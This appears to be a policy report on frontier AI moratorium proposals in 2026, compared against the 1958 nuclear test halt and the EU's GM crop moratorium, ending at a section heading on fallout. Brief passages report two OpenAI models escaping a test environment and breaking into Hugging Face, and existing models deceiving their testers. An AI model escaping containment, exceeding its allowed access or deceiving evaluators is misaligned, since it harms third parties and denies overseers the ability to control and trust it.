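# Conditions for a campaign-won moratorium on frontier AI: what nuclear testing and GM crops show

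## The two halts and what AI campaigners ask for

In November 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons, and none of them tested again for almost three years. From about 1998 to 2004 the European Union approved no new genetically modified (GM) crops, which are plants whose genes scientists have altered in the laboratory rather than by ordinary breeding. Both halts came after years of petitions, marches and press campaigns. In 2026 a growing number of people want a similar halt to the training of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Two members of the US Congress have proposed one in a bill, and more than 60 civil society organisations and experts have called for one worldwide. Over a thousand employees of AI companies have made a similar-sounding request that would not in itself stop anything.

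How far the halts to nuclear testing and GM crops can serve as a guide to a moratorium on frontier AI depends first on exactly what each halt stopped and what a moratorium would stop now.

### Frontier AI training

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large set of numbers, which are set by training. A computer gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts all the numbers slightly to improve its predictions. It repeats this over trillions of words. Developers then train the model further on tasks such as writing code, where they can reward answers that pass a check. The finished model is a file. Running it to answer a question is a separate activity, and each answer costs a tiny fraction of what the training cost. Frontier AI training means the computing runs that produce the most capable models, not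 the use of existing models.

Engineers measure a training run by how many arithmetic operations it uses. A run of 10²⁵ operations would take 10,000 specialised chips about a month if each sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Frontier runs are now larger. Only a few companies can pay for them: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's xAI in the United States. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are close enough behind that they regularly come up in arguments about stopping.

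### What counts as a moratorium

A moratorium is a halt to a defined activity that is meant to be temporary or open to review. A legislature can impose it, governments can agree on it, or it can exist only in practice, when everyone who could carry on the activity refrains. A moratorium can last for decades. The one on commercial whaling took effect in 1986 and is still in force.

A moratorium, unlike a permanent ban, comes with a date, a condition or at least an understanding that someone will look at the question again. Those who impose a ban do not expect to lift it, though a later parliament may.

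In a slowdown the activity continues at a lower rate. Much of what AI executives and politicians proposed in 2026 was a slowdown, under which companies could keep training models. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked AI companies to "pace the frontier" by coordinating a slowdown, and Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly backed the idea, according to the agency report in Deccan Chronicle's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026). In a statement from the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws had already urged the companies to set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing.

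A voluntary delay is a single developer's decision to put off its own work. It binds nobody else, and the developer can reverse it at will.

Finally, a treaty is a legal instrument that can impose either a moratorium or a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a moratorium by treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the scale of AI training until development can go ahead without the dangers its drafters fear, while people keep the AI applications they have. The test ban treaty of 1963 included no such condition for lifting its restrictions.

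The names campaigners give their demands are a poor guide to which of these they want. In October 2025 thousands of people signed a statement calling for a "prohibition" on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task, until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be developed safely and strong public support. One signatory, commenting under the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, called it "the moratorium", which is the better word by the definition above. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March, would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. This is a true moratorium, but only on construction, so companies could go on training models in their existing data centers.

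A moratorium is campaign-won if it would have been clearly less likely, later or narrower without organised public pressure. A halt can be a moratorium without being campaign-won, for instance when a government stops a programme to save money.

### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1963

Between 1953 and 1958 the three nuclear powers set off 231 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere to test whether their weapon designs worked. The radioactive dust from these tests, known as fallout, frightened people around the world. Most of the dates below come from *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents with a narrative introduction.

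- End of March 1958: the Soviet Union announces that it is halting its tests unilaterally. The announcement is a move in the contest with Washington for world opinion, and it puts the American government under heavy pressure.
- Summer 1958: scientists from both sides meet in Geneva to work out whether instruments could detect a secret test. They finish their report on 21 August.
- 22 August 1958: President Eisenhower offers to stop American tests for one year if the Soviet Union and Britain do the same.
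- September to early November 1958: all three countries, the Soviet Union included, rush through a last series of tests. Negotiations on a permanent ban open in Geneva on 31 October. After two final Soviet explosions in the first days of November, testing stops.
- End of 1959: the American pledge runs out. Eisenhower declares his country free to resume and promises to give notice first. None of the three resumes.
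- February 1960: France, which has promised nothing, explodes its first bomb in the Sahara.
- 1 September 1961: the Soviet Union resumes testing in the middle of a crisis over Berlin. The United States follows underground two weeks later and in the atmosphere the next spring. The two countries test more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.
- 5 August 1963: the three governments sign the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow.

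The test moratorium, which lasted from November 1958 to September 1961, covered explosions of every size in every place, including underground. It did not restrict the weapons themselves. Factories went on producing designs that had already passed their tests, and the American stockpile roughly tripled between 1958 and 1961. The halt rested on declarations that each government could withdraw, not on a treaty. After the end of 1959, the United States was still not testing, but it had promised little more than to give notice before it resumed.

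The 1963 treaty was nearly the opposite. Its duration is unlimited, though a party may withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests. It bans tests in the air, in space and under water, but underground tests stayed legal because the two sides could not agree on inspections. Burr and Montford judge that the treaty even helped the arms race by making underground testing routine, but they also call it a public health success because it ended atmospheric testing by the superpowers. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere for years.

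Strictly, then, only the halt of 1958 to 1961 was a moratorium. It covered all nuclear tests, whereas the later treaty permanently banned only some. Campaigners at the time wanted a permanent ban on all of them.

### GM crops in the European Union, 1996 to 2004

A company that wanted to sell a GM crop in the European Union, whether for sowing or as an import, needed approval that applied in all member countries. Governments voted on each application, and the European Commission, the Union's executive, stepped in when they could not agree.

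- 1996: the Union clears an American soya bean that tolerates weedkiller. The first shipments reach European ports in the autumn.
- 1997: Austria and Luxembourg ban a GM maize that the Union has just approved. They use a clause that lets a country act alone if it sees a new risk. Other governments follow.
- 1998: the last approvals. A group of crops passes in April, among them an insect-resistant maize. A carnation follows in October, and then the approvals stop.
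- June 1999: at a meeting of environment ministers, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declare that they will work to suspend new approvals until the Union has rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. These five have enough votes between them to obstruct. Seven other governments sign a milder declaration.
- 2001 to 2003: the Union adopts a stricter law on releasing GM organisms, and then the rules on labelling and tracing.
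- May 2004: the Commission approves the import of a GM sweetcorn for food. It is the first new approval in more than five years.

Accounts of the EU GM moratorium differ over its dates because nobody ever proclaimed it. Some writers date its start to October 1998, when approvals stopped, and others to June 1999, when the five governments said openly what they were doing. Some date its end to 2002, when the stricter law took effect, and others to 2004, when the EU next approved a crop. A World Trade Organization panel, ruling in 2006 on complaints from the United States, Canada and Argentina, found a moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, but it had no reason to look past August 2003, the month in which the WTO set it up. For judging what a campaign can stop, the relevant period is about 1998 to 2004, when the EU approved no new GM crops.

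No law forbade approvals during these years. The old procedure remained in force and companies kept filing applications, but these went undecided.

The moratorium was narrow in scope. The Union stopped admitting new products, but those it had already approved stayed legal except where a national ban kept them out. Europe kept importing GM soya for animal feed, and Spanish farmers grew insect-resistant maize throughout the moratorium. Companies could still run field trials with permission from national authorities, though they ran fewer, and no EU rule prevented them from developing new varieties and selling them in the Americas. The Union did not approve a new GM crop for growing, as opposed to importing, until 2010.

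The two halts applied at different stages. The nuclear powers gave up a step in developing weapons, while the European Union closed its market to products that companies had already developed. Both halts left the existing stock in place, bombs in one case and soya and maize in the other.

A halt to frontier AI training would resemble the nuclear case in this respect, since it would prevent the next model from being made. A halt on the European pattern would keep new models off the market in one region while companies went on training them. That might be worth having for campaigners who worry about fraud or lost jobs. Others fear losing control of the systems, and a sales ban would not address that risk because a model can do damage before anyone sells it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts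 AI models and data. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that one of the two was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the bill on 23 September. The bill combines a permanent ban with a moratorium, which cover different things.

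The ban applies to superintelligence, which Sanders and Casar's own summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines as a system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The ban also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Matching human performance is a lower threshold than most uses of "superintelligence" imply. Press accounts of the bill as introduced mention only systems that exceed human ability, so the sponsors may have raised the threshold.

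The moratorium applies to "advanced AI", which means systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold to identify models that may pose systemic risks. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about twice that amount, so the pause would affect developers several years behind the frontier as well as the companies at it. Casar has stressed that the bill would not pause all AI. Because the pause concerns development, models already on sale would presumably remain available.

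That is less certain because Casar also pointed to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists these as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for the regulator to watch, which is much weaker than a ban. If these characteristics are banned, the ban would be hard to confine to future models, because developers have already found existing models deceiving their testers.

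The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has issued clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get approval before deploying a system to the public. The sponsors propose penalties for violations of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and what they call the corporate death penalty for companies.

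This lets whoever runs the executive branch decide how long the pause lasts. A president could prolong it by leaving posts in the department empty, or end it within months by appointing people quickly and having them issue minimal rules. The European moratorium was also a halt until new rules existed, and those rules came about four years after the ministers' declarations.

The order would come from Congress and bind developers in the United States. The bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements and use tools such as export controls to prevent anyone from building superintelligence elsewhere. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders presents the domestic pause as a way to hold companies to their own promises. Anthropic, for example, said in 2023 that it would pause the scaling of its models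 if they outran its safeguards. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

### The civil society call

On 29 September 2026, organisations working on digital rights, labour, the environment and civil liberties jointly called for an immediate global moratorium. The "60+" in the title of Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* includes individual experts as well as groups. Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press freedom organisation that signed the statement, reproduces it in *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026).

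Its signatories want to stop far more than Sanders and Casar do, asking for an end to the development, deployment and sale of frontier AI. They want governments to impose the moratorium and start negotiating a binding agreement. They want companies to stop immediately, without waiting for governments. They also ask investors to pause their financing, disclose their holdings and press the companies they own to stop.

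Read at face value, a moratorium on "deployment and sale" would take existing products away from their users, which neither historical halt did, since the signatories define frontier AI as advanced or autonomous models that could cause severe or widespread harm and say that such harm is already happening. They give no threshold, in computing operations or any other measure. A regulator would have to decide whether the chatbot on an office worker's computer falls inside the definition, and much of the opposition to the moratorium would depend on that decision.

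The moratorium would last until five conditions hold:

- independent bodies assess and certify models before release, with effective means of containing them and shutting them down;
- companies disclose what they spend on safety, along with incidents and failed tests;
- companies have a legal duty to prevent harm to people and the environment, and their executives face civil and criminal liability;
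- governments prohibit capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including AI that improves itself faster than people can contain;
- strict controls apply to AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

It is a moratorium by the definition because it can be lifted, but meeting the conditions for lifting it would take a long time. Most of them need new legislation, in principle in every country that matters, and the fourth is a permanent ban that would outlast the moratorium. Eisenhower's offer of August 1958, by contrast, ran for one year and asked only that two other governments do the same.

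### The employees' letter

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, a week or so after the news about Hugging Face. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and over 1,200 on the next. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger thezvi, put the signatories at about 4 percent of the combined staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and close to 10 percent at Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies.

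The signatories write that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that society may need "the option to buy time". Competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone, and the technical and legal tools for slowing down together do not exist. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They do not ask any company to stop or slow down for now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

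Set beside the two historical halts, the three demands look like this:

| | What stops | What carries on | For how long | By whose order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium | All nuclear test explosions | Production and deployment of weapons | One year on offer, nearly three in practice | Three governments, each for itself |
| EU GM moratorium | New approvals | Approved crops, imports, field trials | Until new rules; about 1998 to 2004 | No formal order; governments withheld consent |
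| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence; development of systems at or above 10²⁵ operations | Smaller systems | Superintelligence for good; the rest until a new department has staff and rules | US Congress |
| Civil society call | Development, deployment, sale and financing of frontier AI | AI outside the signatories' definition | Until five conditions hold | Governments, with companies and investors to act at once |
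| Employees' letter | Nothing at present | Everything | No period | US government, which would help to build the tools |

### Delays and requests for powers

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion and added security controls (Kahn, 2026). Like a moratorium, the pause was temporary and applied to a well-defined activity, but it covered only one company. OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and resume, and its competitors were free to keep training. This was a voluntary delay, as is Anthropic's decision to put off its next large training run until January 2027, which Amodei announced on 30 November. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made the same distinction to Fortune (2026) about earlier changes of pace at the companies. He asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow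 down".

The history of nuclear testing complicates this a little, because the test moratorium also consisted of decisions that each government made for itself and could revoke. The Soviet Union's solo halt in March 1958 was also a voluntary delay, and it lasted about six months, until Soviet tests resumed in the autumn. A moratorium began only when all three countries then testing had stopped. If every frontier AI company suspended training at the same time and kept to it, that would be a moratorium in practice, even without a law.

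OpenAI's two-week pause fails the separate test of being campaign-won more clearly than it fails on coverage. A security breach prompted the pause, and there is no sign that the company acted because of organised public pressure.

The employees' letter fails for a different reason. It is organised pressure, though of an unusual kind, because the companies were involved. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But granting the request in full would not stop any training run now under way. A government with the power to slow AI may never use it, or may use it only to slow development rather than halt it.

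The request can still be useful to people who want a halt. The Geneva meeting of 1958 did not itself stop any tests. Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had agreed to it with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, as a first step, before deciding on a moratorium. The scientists reported that a network of 170 control posts could detect most tests above a certain size, and Eisenhower made his offer the next day. By then the Soviet Union had been asking for a joint halt for months, and tests were a public issue in many countries. "Pacing the Frontier" asks for the equivalent of the Geneva report and leaves open whether anyone should make an offer like Eisenhower's.

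## What two past cases can show

A feature that both halts shared did not necessarily help cause them. Both began in the autumn of a year ending in eight (1958 for nuclear tests and 1998 for GM approvals), which is a coincidence. Other shared features, such as worried voters and sympathetic ministers, could also be coincidences, or could have mattered less than they seem to in hindsight.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

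A condition is necessary for a halt if no halt ever happens without it, and sufficient if a halt always follows once it is in place. Oxygen is necessary for a fire but not sufficient, since a room can be full of oxygen without catching fire. Most conditions in politics are weaker than either and only raise the odds, as dry weather does for fires. Halts are more common among campaigns that have such a condition than among those that lack it.

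Two successes can prove that a condition is unnecessary if one of the campaigns won without it. The EU stopped approving GM crops while the United States continued, so a moratorium does not always need a matching halt abroad. It does not always need a disaster either, since no GM crop had caused one. But two successes cannot prove that a condition is necessary, because a third campaign might win without it.

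Successful campaigns can't show whether public support is enough to win. Showing that it isn't enough requires a campaign that had public support and lost. Failures are also needed to judge whether support improves a campaign's odds. Suppose that twelve campaigns had majority support and two of them won. If campaigns without majority support also won one time in six, popularity made no difference to the odds. But someone who looked only at the two winners would see that both had majority support and wrongly conclude that it explained their success.

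McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, a study for the American research organisation CNA, chose cases with this problem in mind. To find out when rival great powers cooperate on nuclear dangers, he picked a failure, a success and a mixed case. The failure is Open Skies, Eisenhower's July 1955 proposal that each side let the other photograph its territory from the air, which the Soviet Union rejected within two weeks. The success is an understanding reached between 1964 and 1966 about nuclear weapons in NATO, which opened the way to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The mixed case is the test moratorium, which succeeded but later collapsed.

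McDonnell concludes that cooperation is more likely to start and to last when neither side expects to gain an advantage over the other, when leaders look years ahead, and when cheating is hard to hide. Three cases can support at most this kind of claim about likelihood. The claims are also about governments, and none of the three cases is a mass campaign that tried to stop something and failed.

### The nuclear freeze campaign

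The American campaign for a nuclear freeze is such a case, and it had broad support from the public and from institutions. In April 1980 Randall Forsberg's defence research institute and three peace organisations called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. On 12 June 1982 nearly a million people rallied for a freeze in New York. Ten states put it to a vote that autumn and nine approved it, with more than eleven million Americans voting in favour, according to *The Freeze Down South* (Roach and Tullos, 1983). Across five polls in 1983, support averaged 72 percent and opposition 20 percent, according to historian Lawrence Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. The Catholic Church, 25 national trade unions and more than 370 city councils endorsed the freeze.

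This was a larger majority than the 63 percent of Americans who favoured a nuclear test ban in 1957 and 1958 (Wittner, *Why Today's Peace Activists Should Not Be Discouraged*, 2008).

No freeze followed. The House of Representatives passed a resolution in May 1983, but it was non-binding and left the two governments to settle when and how a freeze would begin. A week later Congress approved money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads, as Maar recounts in *A Force to be Reckoned With*. The Senate rejected the resolution in November. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform but lost the presidential election to Ronald Reagan, who did not negotiate a freeze in his second term.

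Maar gives two main reasons. First, politicians found they could win votes by publicly supporting the freeze while weakening it in legislation. Second, the White House worked hard to take the issue away from the movement. Its staff tracked the campaign, placed articles in newspapers and sent speakers into the states that were voting. One aide advised that the administration would not win over any significant part of the movement unless it adopted the word "freeze" itself. In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against incoming missiles, which let him promise to end the nuclear danger while still building weapons.

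The freeze campaign shows that neither majority support nor a vote in one chamber of the legislature is enough to secure a halt. It does not show what else was needed, because it differed from its 1958 predecessor in several ways, any of which might explain the outcome. Reagan opposed the freeze, whereas Eisenhower was at least tempted by a test ban. The freeze would have stopped the production and deployment of weapons, which the test moratorium did not restrict. And the Soviet Union had already stopped testing, if only for a few months, when Eisenhower decided in 1958.

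Wittner argues that the freeze campaign was not a failure, because it eventually got what it wanted. Under pressure from the protests, Reagan began to say in 1982 that nobody could win a nuclear war, and in the autumn of 1983 he talked of proposing to the Soviet leader that they abolish nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, had absorbed the ideas of the Western peace movement and met its leaders often. By the early 1990s both countries had made deep cuts and stopped testing. Other historians credit Reagan's own long-standing dislike of nuclear weapons, and Maar, who thinks the campaign was influential, concedes that it lost politically in 1984.

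Even on Wittner's reading, the success came about ten years after the referendums. The last American test took place in September 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. A success that took as long would come too late for a campaign that fears what AI developers may build in the next few years.

### What caused the halts

The successes themselves are open to dispute, since a halt that follows a campaign is not necessarily the campaign's doing.

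Wittner gives the public most of the credit for the 1958 testing halt. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, wanted to test whenever his scientists had an idea ready, and the Pentagon supported him. They lost the argument because Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, came to believe that hostile world opinion was hurting the country more than further tests could help it. In a talk summarised by the Wilson Center, Wittner also credited public opinion and activism with Kennedy's signing of the 1963 treaty.

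Greene's *Eisenhower, Science Advice, and the Nuclear Test-Ban Debate, 1945-1963* centres on the president and his scientists. In Greene's account, Eisenhower strongly wanted a test ban for his own reasons, to ease tension with Moscow and slow the arms race, but he depended on experts to tell him whether the United States could safely accept one. Strauss and the physicist Edward Teller told him it could not. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite, the President's Science Advisory Committee under James Killian gained influence. By April 1958 it had concluded that an inspected halt to testing would be in America's military interest once that year's Hardtack test series was over. The minutes that Dulles enclosed with his *Letter From John Foster Dulles to Eisenhower* record both this advice and the continued objections of Strauss and the Pentagon.

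A third explanation begins with Soviet policy. Burr and Montford count the Soviet Union's unilateral halt to testing in March 1958 among the events that broke the deadlock in Washington, along with the new scientific advice and the Geneva experts' report. In *Unarmed Forces*, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that scientists with contacts across the Cold War divide influenced Khrushchev's policy on tests.

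A more cynical explanation is that the two sides stopped when they had nothing urgent left to test. Moscow announced its halt just after a test series "of unprecedented intensity", as Eisenhower put it in a reply quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the exchange. The department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles* records that in July of that year he expected to have to make a political decision soon, so he was inclined to have the Atomic Energy Commission add to Hardtack any further tests it really needed.

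These explanations are more compatible than they appear. The Soviet halt embarrassed Washington only because people in many countries already wanted the tests to end. The full test series is also consistent with public pressure as a cause, since Eisenhower wanted the extra tests done quickly because he thought the pressure would soon force him to stop.

Greene's argument is harder to reconcile with Wittner's, because a president who already wanted a ban might have agreed to one without any marches. But Eisenhower had been considering a moratorium since at least May 1954 and had not acted. Public pressure alone had not produced one either. In September 1956, while his Democratic opponent Adlai Stevenson was campaigning for an end to tests, Eisenhower ordered a study of a ban and cited people's fear of radiation. Other officials objected, and the study came to nothing. By 1958 the public was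 still worried, but his scientific advice had also become more favorable to a ban and the Soviet Union had stopped testing. Most likely, public pressure was close to indispensable in this case but not sufficient.

The campaigners' own contribution to the test ban remains uncertain. The American documents mostly show officials worrying about "world opinion", which is not the same as petitions and marches. Fallout from the American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini in March 1954 sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of them, which would have frightened people even without a campaign. Pearson (1999), reviewing Wittner's *Resisting The Bomb*, asks whether the test ban was a victory for the movement or for statesmen influenced by their people's anxieties. A mostly sympathetic reviewer in New Politics finds that Wittner sometimes overstates what the movement achieved.

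The test moratorium probably still counts as campaign-won, because organisers need not have been the only cause and they helped turn alarm about one accident into a lasting demand to end all tests. The case that campaigners won the 1963 treaty is weaker. Burr and Montford name the spread of nuclear weapons, above all to China, as one of Kennedy's central motives, and the Cuban missile crisis had just frightened both governments.

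### Harrison's estimates

In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison (2023) studied six technologies that governments, companies or universities had restrained, and estimated how much protest had raised the chance of each outcome. "Protest" here includes open letters and other public advocacy as well as demonstrations.

| Outcome | Added by protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Stricter British climate targets, 2019 | 40–70 |
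| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard experiment in dimming sunlight | 30–60 |
| EU GM moratorium | 30–50 |
| Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze | 20–40 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, a similar British experiment | 10–30 |
| Germany's exit from nuclear power | 10–30 |
| First national bans on CFCs, which damage the ozone layer | 5–25 |
| Nuclear arms treaties after Reagan's change of tone | 5–15 |
| Kazakhstan giving up its nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
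| Sweden abandoning its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |

Each figure is the probability of the outcome with protests minus the probability without them, not how often such campaigns win. If the EU had a 20 percent chance of halting GM approvals without protests, the estimate of 30 to 50 percentage points means that protests raised that chance to between 50 and 70 percent.

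The numbers are Harrison's judgements, made after two to five hours of reading about each case, and he warns that he may have missed important factors. He also disclosed that he had taken part in AI protests. The GM estimate is better supported than the rest because he wrote a separate study of those protests after 70 to 80 hours of reading and a survey of six historians. None of the estimates covers the test moratorium or the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

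Harrison's first definition of the figures was also wrong. He subtracted the probability of the outcome without protests from 100 percent, which assumed that the protests had made the outcome certain. Jobst Heitzig pointed out in a comment that an event can happen without having been certain beforehand, so the method overstated the influence of protest by an unknown amount. Harrison changed the definition but did not say whether he had re-estimated the numbers.

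The selection of cases is a bigger problem than any single number. Harrison looked for technologies that people had restrained and where protest might have played a part, so the table is little help in estimating how often protest fails. There may also be a bias in the other direction. Another commenter suggested, and Harrison agreed, that people forget successful protests because the defeated technology comes to look doomed from the start, while unsuccessful protests go on for years and stay in view. A fair sample would need both successful and failed campaigns, chosen before anyone looked at the results, and nobody seems to have assembled one for campaigns to halt technologies.

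### Railways or GM crops

Even a sound estimate for GM crops would be of little use if AI were a different kind of technology. Mikhail Samin raised this objection in a comment on Harrison's essay. He wrote that none of the industries in the table had been willing to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, and that governments had not seen any of them as uniquely important for competing with other countries. He thought AI was more like the railways. In his view, campaigners would need a clear scientific consensus that AI threatened human survival to make politicians treat it like CFCs, and imitating movements that had protested against useful technologies could do harm.

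The essay responded to a related argument by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. His book *The Coming Wave* holds that general-purpose technologies, which find uses across the whole economy as electricity did, always spread in the end. Harrison replied that whether a technology can be restrained depends more on what drives its development than on how general it is. Individual tinkerers developed electricity and the telephone, whereas a handful of very large companies are developing frontier AI amid rivalry between the United States and China. The better comparisons are therefore technologies with similar commercial and military forces behind them, such as nuclear weapons, nuclear power and GM crops. He added that a technology that eventually spreads can still be delayed for a long time. The Ottoman Empire, one of Suleyman's examples, had no printing press until 1727.

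He replied to Samin that the biotechnology, fossil fuel and nuclear industries had lobbied on a scale similar to that of the technology companies, and that some of Reagan's advisers and some Swedish politicians had thought nuclear weapons vital to national security. He accepted that AI might be more strategically important than his other examples. He said little about railways, only wondering how profitable and strategic they had been.

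The argument about drivers is sound within limits, but it no longer helps the GM comparison much. In 2023 Harrison could point out that OpenAI was worth about $30 billion and Anthropic about $5 billion. Both companies are now worth many times more, and governments take far more interest in them. If drivers matter most, the GM case has become a worse guide to AI each year. Nuclear testing is closer to AI in military importance, but it had no customers and earned no profits, so neither case combines military and commercial drivers as AI does.

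### A rule for when an actor stops

Some way of keeping track of the conditions is useful, because they work on different parts of the same decision. The rule that follows is a device of this report. It comes from none of the historians, and nobody has measured its terms. An actor, which may be a company or a government, halts when

C > V − A + (1 − r)D

- C is the political and commercial cost of going on.
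- V is the value the actor loses by stopping, even if its rival stops too.
- A is the value of what a halt still permits.
- D is the extra loss if the actor stops and its rival goes on.
- r is the chance, as the actor sees it, that the rival will stop.

The left side is the loss from continuing, and the right side is the expected loss from stopping. With V = 10, A = 6, D = 8 and C = 6 in arbitrary units, an actor that sees a 25 percent chance of its rival stopping has an expected loss from stopping of 10 − 6 + 0.75 × 8 = 10. It would lose only 6 by continuing, so it continues. If it puts the chance at 90 percent, the expected loss from stopping falls to 10 − 6 + 0.1 × 8 = 4.8, so it stops. The two losses are equal when the actor puts the chance at 75 percent. If its estimate stays at 25 percent, it will stop only if the loss from continuing rises above 10.

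Visible harm, public opposition with allies in office, and buyers' refusal of the product all raise C. Refusal may also lower V, because a product that nobody wants is worth less to its maker. Stopping means giving up little when V is small or A is large. A rival's halt and a reliable way to verify it both raise r.

The competing explanations of 1958 concern different terms. Campaigners raised C. Killian's committee persuaded Eisenhower that V was smaller than Strauss had claimed, and the extra Hardtack tests reduced it further. The Soviet announcement raised both r and C, since Moscow had stopped and the world was watching to see whether Washington would follow. In 1956, when only C had risen, there was no moratorium. Reagan also faced a high C, but a freeze would have left him a much smaller A than Eisenhower had, and he lowered C by changing what he said about nuclear war.

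The rule treats each actor as unified, but Eisenhower's government was divided. Its terms can also affect one another. For example, a rival has less to gain by breaking a halt that permits a great deal. The rule is better for working out the direction of a change's effect than for predicting a date.

When an actor can block a decision, the same kinds of costs and benefits matter, but the outcome depends on how they add up for that actor. The EU moratorium on GM crops depended on the costs and benefits to the five governments that could obstruct approvals, however differently the American seed company Monsanto saw the balance.

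## Harm that people can see

Harm raises the political cost of going on with an activity, but only if people connect the two. Smoke from a factory chimney makes the connection easy. A slight rise in cancer across a continent does not, even if it kills more people. Four tests pick out the kind of harm that can move a government:

- It has already happened, so campaigners can point to a victim or a measurement instead of a forecast.
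- People can trace it to the technology.
- It reaches ordinary people who did not choose the risk.
- It recurs for as long as the activity goes on, so a halt promises relief.

Visible harm, for this purpose, is harm that passes all four.

A warning shot is an incident in which a technology does serious harm, or shows that it could, short of catastrophe. A trigger event is a shocking, widely publicised event that shifts public opinion, whether or not a technology caused harm in it. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979 was both. A near miss that only engineers hear about is a warning shot but not a trigger event, while Rosa Parks's arrest in 1955 was a trigger event that didn't involve a technology.

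### How fallout reached children

A nuclear explosion near the ground vaporises the bomb and the soil or water beneath it, and the fireball carries the debris upwards. Coarse particles fall within a few hundred kilometres. Large explosions also throw fine particles more than 10 kilometres up, into the stratosphere, where they can stay for years before settling over the whole world. By the early 1960s the tests had left traces in soil, water and polar ice everywhere on Earth, as Simon, Bouville and Land of the US National Cancer Institute wrote in American Scientist (2006).

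The ingredient that caused most concern was strontium-90, which takes about 28 years to lose half its radioactivity. It behaves chemically like calcium. Rain washes it onto pasture, grass takes it up, cows eat the grass, and some of it passes into their milk. When a child drinks the milk, the strontium is built into the child's bones along with the calcium. Milk supplied about half the strontium-90 in the human diet, according to *Baby Tooth Survey*, a leaflet given to parents by the Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of scientists and citizens in St. Louis, Missouri. Little of the strontium leaves the body. Rosenthal's *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children* puts the turnover at less than 8 percent a year in the spine and at zero in the teeth. Scientists feared that years of radiation from inside the bone would cause cancer in the bone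 and marrow.

### Bravo and the Lucky Dragon

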